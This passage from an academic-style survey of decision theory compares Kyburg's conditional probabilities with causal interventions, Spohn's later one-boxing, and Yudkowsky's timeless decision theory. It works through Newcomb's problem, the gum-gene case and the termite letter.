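Whether the principle counts against Kyburg depends on how one calculates his conditional probabilities. Suppose an agent's probability for the million is 0.9 if she takes one box, 0.1 if she takes both, and 0.3 overall. If the conditional probabilities are ratios of her current probabilities, the overall figure must be a weighted average of the other two, which implies that she is 25% likely to take one box. Spohn prohibited implicit probabilities of this kind. But if she looks for the right reference class separately for each figure, the three figures may come from different classes and need not imply any probability for her act. The objection largely fails on this reading, which suits Kyburg's general theory better.

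The principle also supports two-boxing less than Ledwig's elimination suggests. A model could list one set of probabilities for taking one box and another for taking both, without assigning a probability to either act. If the first set gave the million a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.1, the model would satisfy the principle and recommend one box. To reach the opposite answer, Spohn added that the probability of an earlier prediction must be the same whichever act the agent considers, a claim that one-boxers reject.

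### Supposing an act and learning of it

Like Kyburg, Weirich (1983) distinguished a conditional probability from the probability one would have after learning the condition. He gave three kinds of counterexample to equating them, involving probabilities of probabilities, of possible future actions, and of conditional statements.

Future actions can cause trouble for the usual claim that a conditional probability is the probability one would assign after learning that the condition holds. Suppose a woman has a job offer and plans to keep looking for other jobs this month before she replies. Given that she will accept the offer, she is 90% likely to spend the month looking. If she learned today that she would accept, she would see no point in looking, and the probability would drop close to zero. A defender of the claim can reply that she has learned two things, that she will accept and that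 she now knows it, and that the probability given both was low all along. This seems right, but it means that an agent who wants to use Jeffrey's formula has to say whether the condition is that she does the act or that she knows she will do it.

### Spohn's change of mind

For about thirty years, Spohn recommended taking both boxes. Two-boxers say they end up with less money because the predictor rewards irrationality, an answer he came to find self-pitying. In his 2012 paper, Spohn accepts Eells's assumption that the act and the prediction have a common cause, but suggests that this cause is the agent's own decision. If she resolves early enough to take one box, her resolve causes both the favorable prediction and the act. It is then rational for her to have that resolve, and when the boxes arrive she acts on it.

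Spohn compares this with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who intends, by midnight, to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next day. A brain scan detects the intention, and the reward does not depend on drinking the toxin. On Spohn's view, a rational person decides before midnight to drink, collects the money, and drinks without reopening the question.

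The smoking case can have the same structure. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn still says a person with the desire should smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, he says she should not have the desire and so should not smoke. This is less convincing than the toxin case, since people can seldom get rid of a desire by seeing that it is harmful. In Newcomb's problem, the agent usually hears about the boxes after the predictor has finished, so Spohn has to say she was committed to one box all along without having thought about it. He admits this may be the weak part of his account.

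### Finding the dependence that matters

All these proposals rely on causal knowledge. Eells's agent has to know that a common cause can affect her act only through her beliefs and desires, and Spohn's has to know whether the predictor responds to her decision or to something that causes it. Jeffrey hoped to describe causal judgements without causal terms, by identifying which conditional probabilities stay fixed. In his dissertation, Eells similarly proposed a way to detect many of an agent's causal beliefs from her probabilities for statements without causal concepts. If these methods work, they show what an agent believes about causes, but not whether those beliefs are true or how she could have reached them from frequencies.

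Frequencies alone can mislead here. Among the people with a craving in the earlier example, smokers and non-smokers carry the disease factor equally often, which is why smoking is harmless for them. Now suppose that smoking causes a disease, but only by leaving tar in the lungs. Among people with the same amount of tar, smokers and non-smokers would fall ill equally often, so the table would show the same pattern even though smoking is harmful. Comparing people with the same amount of tar hides this real effect, whereas comparing people with the same craving removes a misleading correlation. Choosing the right comparison requires already knowing that the craving leads to smoking and that smoking leads to the tar.

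## Conditioning on one's own acts in causal models and agent foundations

A causal graph records knowledge of this kind, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. From the 1990s on, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others used such graphs to state exactly how seeing someone smoke differs from making them smoke. An intervention sets a variable from outside and erases the arrows that lead into it, so its usual causes no longer affect it. Pearl writes do(A) for an intervention that sets the act A. The probability of a state S is then

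P(S|do(A)) = P(K1) × P(S|A and K1) + P(K2) × P(S|A and K2) + …

where K1, K2 and so on are the possible values of the common causes of the act and the state. The ordinary conditional probability P(S|A) is the same sum with P(K1|A) and P(K2|A) as the weights. Seeing the act changes how likely each cause is, and setting it does not. The graph also deals with the tar. Since tar is an effect of smoking, K does not include it.

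Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, gives an example where the two calculations point in opposite directions. A gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses, while gum itself gives some protection. The death rates are:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Suppose that half of all people have the gene, and that 95% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers chew gum. About 85% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 15% of non-chewers. If the probability of having the gene is instead kept at one half whether or not a person chews, the probability of death is 48.5% for chewing and 55% for not chewing, so a person who wants to live should chew.

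These are the same unconditional weights that Skyrms and Lewis used, so in Newcomb's problem the do-formula also favors taking both boxes.

### How far this matches Kyburg's distinction

If Kyburg's stochastic independence concerns chances, it is close to the condition that P(S|do(A)) is the same for every act. If it concerns frequencies, the two conditions differ, because 85% and 15% are frequencies too.

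The epistemic sense has no fixed counterpart in the graph, because it depends on what the agent knows. Someone who knows only the overall statistics gets 85% by adding "I chew gum" to her body of knowledge. Someone who knows that she has the gene gets 89% if she chews and 99% if she does not. The do-formula gives her the same two figures, because her probability for having the gene is 1. The two kinds of conditioning therefore agree for an agent who knows the causes of her own act, the kind of agent Eells described.

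Another difference is that Kyburg's rules select among known frequencies, whereas the do-formula gives no number until someone has supplied a causal graph. The same frequencies often fit several graphs, as they did with the craving and the tar.

Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that intervening is a form of conditioning. A person who observes an act learns that a certain statement is true, while a person who intervenes learns the stronger statement that she has made it true. Rudolf Carnap's "principle of total evidence" requires her to use everything she knows, so she should condition on the stronger statement.

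Huber uses models in which equations determine every variable except some background variables, whose causes lie outside the model. Each setting of the background variables leads to exactly one possible world. An intervention replaces the equation for the act with a fixed value. Each background setting keeps its probability, but that probability is now assigned to the world with the same background in which the agent performs the act. Huber gets the same result by conditioning on the act together with each background setting, then averaging with the settings' original probabilities. On this view, at least one version of causal decision theory is a kind of evidential decision theory.

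The causal figure would then fall under Kyburg's epistemic sense. If an agent adds "something made me chew gum, whatever my genes" to her body of knowledge, the natural reference class is people whom a researcher randomly assigned to chew gum. In the example, 48.5% of them die.

But it isn't clear that a person deliberating may add that statement. Huber holds that her evidence often includes the fact that she brings about the act all by herself. A one-boxer can deny this in Newcomb's problem. If the player's choice were cut off from its usual causes, examining her beforehand would not help anyone predict it, and the predictor's 90% record would not apply to her.

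### A choice as the output of a computation

Yudkowsky objected to interventions on similar grounds. He works in agent foundations, which studies how an agent, especially an artificial one, should reason and choose when it is part of the world it reasons about. An intervention has to come from outside the graph, but nothing is outside a graph of the whole universe, experimenters included. Yudkowsky also thought it strange for a player to model her own case with a different hypothesis from the one that successfully predicted everyone else in her position. Kyburg's rules require her, for much the same reason, to base her probabilities on the predictor's general record.

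In his post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky adds that a player who relies on interventions will make bad forecasts. Suppose that half of all players take one box and the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice. The do-formula gives a player who takes both boxes a 50% chance of finding the million, but only 10% of such players find it. Stalnaker (1980) had already given two-boxers a reply. They should use one probability to choose and another to revise their beliefs, so a person who has rationally taken both boxes should bet that she will not get the million. This position is consistent, so Yudkowsky's objection applies only to people who use the do-formula for forecasting.

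Yudkowsky's own theory keeps interventions but moves them to a different node in the causal graph. Suppose a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to multiply 123 by 456, and someone knows the exact physical state of each but hasn't worked out the product. By the usual rules for causal graphs, this person's remaining uncertainty about one display should be unrelated to their uncertainty about the other. Yet if they hear that the Mars display shows 56,088, they will conclude that the Venus display shows it too. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown result of the computation, with arrows to both displays.

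In timeless decision theory, the agent treats its choice as the output of a computation. It conditions on what it knows about the computation's starting state, then works out what would follow from each possible output. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has modeled the same computation, so the prediction changes along with the output, and the agent takes one box. In the gum example, the gene may influence which computation a person runs, but the gene does not depend on the output. Once the agent has taken account of its own starting state, chewing gum is no further evidence about the gene, so it chews.

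Nozick had challenged one-boxers to say what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like the gene. Yudkowsky begins his answer with a causal decision theorist who can irrevocably resolve to take one box before the predictor examines her. She would do so, because the resolution would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She has no such reason to resolve to avoid gum. The difference is real, and Spohn's later defense of one-boxing relies on something similar. But the difference doesn't by itself show what an agent should do if she made no resolution and the box is already full or empty.

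Martin Gardner made that worry more vivid in 1974. In his version, the box holds a large number, and the player wins the million if the number is prime. The predictor wrote down a prime only if it foresaw one-boxing. Nobody can make a number prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that nobody can change the output of their own decision either, and that an agent still determines that output by deciding. On his account, the predictor's choice of number depends on the decision, but whether that number is prime does not depend on anything.

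### Likeness and influence

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes the family of theories that includes timeless decision theory. It states the central question of decision theory as "How exactly do we condition our probabilities on our possible decisions?" Kyburg's 1980 paper addresses nearly the same question, but there is no evidence that it influenced this work. Yudkowsky's 2010 references include Ledwig's dissertation and an article by Eells, but nothing by Kyburg. The closest link is a short post, *Newcomb's Problem standard positions*, in which Yudkowsky recommends the dissertation as a summary of existing thinking. Ledwig did cite Kyburg elsewhere, in the congress paper, so indirect influence is possible.

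Kyburg had his own connection to computer science. *Against Conditionalization* (Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos, 1988), a report from the philosophy and computer science departments at the University of Rochester, continued his criticism of conditionalization. This connection makes it less surprising that similar questions arose in both fields, but it is not evidence that work in one led to work in the other.

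The resemblance is also only partial. Kyburg's epistemic sense can recommend both taking one box and chewing gum if the agent knows her own urges and the predictor's record holds for players of every inclination, so a different case is needed to distinguish it from timeless decision theory. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, likewise argue that evidential decision theory is flawed but that Newcomb's problem does not show it, since functional decision theory, a relative of timeless decision theory, gives the same verdict there.

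Arbital describes a suitable case. The owner of an apartment complex receives a letter from someone known to be honest and good at predicting people. The sender asks for $1,000 and states that either the building has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to fix, or the sender predicted that the owner would pay, but not both. Suppose that 1% of buildings have termites, that the sender predicts correctly 99% of the time whether the owner pays or refuses, and that the sender writes whenever the statement is true. Given the letter, the probability of termites is 50% if the owner refuses and about 0.01% if she pays. Her expected loss is $500,000 if she refuses and about $1,100 if she pays, so under Jeffrey's rule she should pay.

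But paying does nothing about termites. Owners who always pay have termites as often as owners who always refuse, and also lose $1,000 nearly every time the sender considers writing to them. According to Arbital, agents who follow logical decision theories refuse, because the owner's decision affects the prediction but not the termites.

| Probability used | Newcomb's problem | Gum | Termite letter |
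|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, from general statistics only | One box | Avoid | Pay |
| Epistemic, for an agent who knows her own urges | One box | Chew | Pay |
| Stochastic, read as chance | Both boxes | Chew | Refuse |
| Timeless decision theory | One box | Chew | Refuse |

The table assumes that the predictor and the letter writer are equally accurate about people of every inclination. Under that assumption, neither of Kyburg's senses gives all three timeless verdicts, because timeless decision theory lets the prediction vary with the choice while holding the gene and the termites fixed. It needs the extra point in its graph to do this. According to Arbital, nobody has a general method for building graphs that include such points. It is also unclear whether the approach can handle much more than the same program running in two places.

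### Agents that can predict themselves

*Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (Lewis 1986) gives the ratio for P(S|A) only when P(A) is positive. An agent that knows its own program can therefore face the same difficulty as Eells's self-aware agent. If it can deduce that it will take both boxes, Jeffrey's rule assigns no value to taking one, so the agent cannot use the rule to explain why it rejects that act.

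The do-formula can fail in the same way, since P(S|A and K) is also a ratio. In the earlier population of a thousand people, for example, it gives no figure for smoking without a craving, because nobody did that. In *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber avoids the problem by giving every possible world a positive probability, including worlds that break the model's equations. Every ratio then has a value, but the agent can never be certain that the model holds.

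One could also have the agent choose at random once in a thousand times, so that no act has probability zero. Suppose that it otherwise takes both boxes and that the predictor can't foresee the random choices. When the agent does take one box, that box will be empty, and the agent will conclude that one-boxing earns nothing. Such a random choice is an intervention, so the conditional probability the agent learns from it is really the causal one.

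Timeless decision theory avoids the division by intervening on the output. The agent assumes each output in turn, so it doesn't have to predict its own choice first. A related approach takes "my program outputs one box" as a premise and looks for a proof of what follows. According to Arbital, this works only some of the time. The danger is that a contradiction implies everything, so if the agent can prove that it will take both boxes, it can also prove that taking one would bring any sum at all.

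Kyburg's theory, too, requires that the agent's body of knowledge leave open which act the agent will perform. A person can usually meet this condition because she has not made up her mind, but a program that can prove what it will do cannot meet it.

### How the predictor works

*When to take one box, when to take two* distinguishes an outside observer's probability that the prediction is correct, based on its frequency in past episodes, from the participant's own probability, based on everything she knows. This distinction resembles Kyburg's concern with reference classes, but the paper recommends taking both boxes in realistic cases even when the two probabilities are equal.

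In those cases the predictor finds statistical patterns in facts such as a participant's age, birthplace and grades. Timeless decision theory might give the same advice, because such a predictor need not model the participant's reasoning. If the prediction depends only on her age and grades, it would be the same even if her deliberation had a different output.

The paper argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as a functionalist would say, the participant cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely and cares only about what the real participant receives. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected gain is $500,000 and the expected cost is $500, so even causal decision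 theory recommends taking one box.
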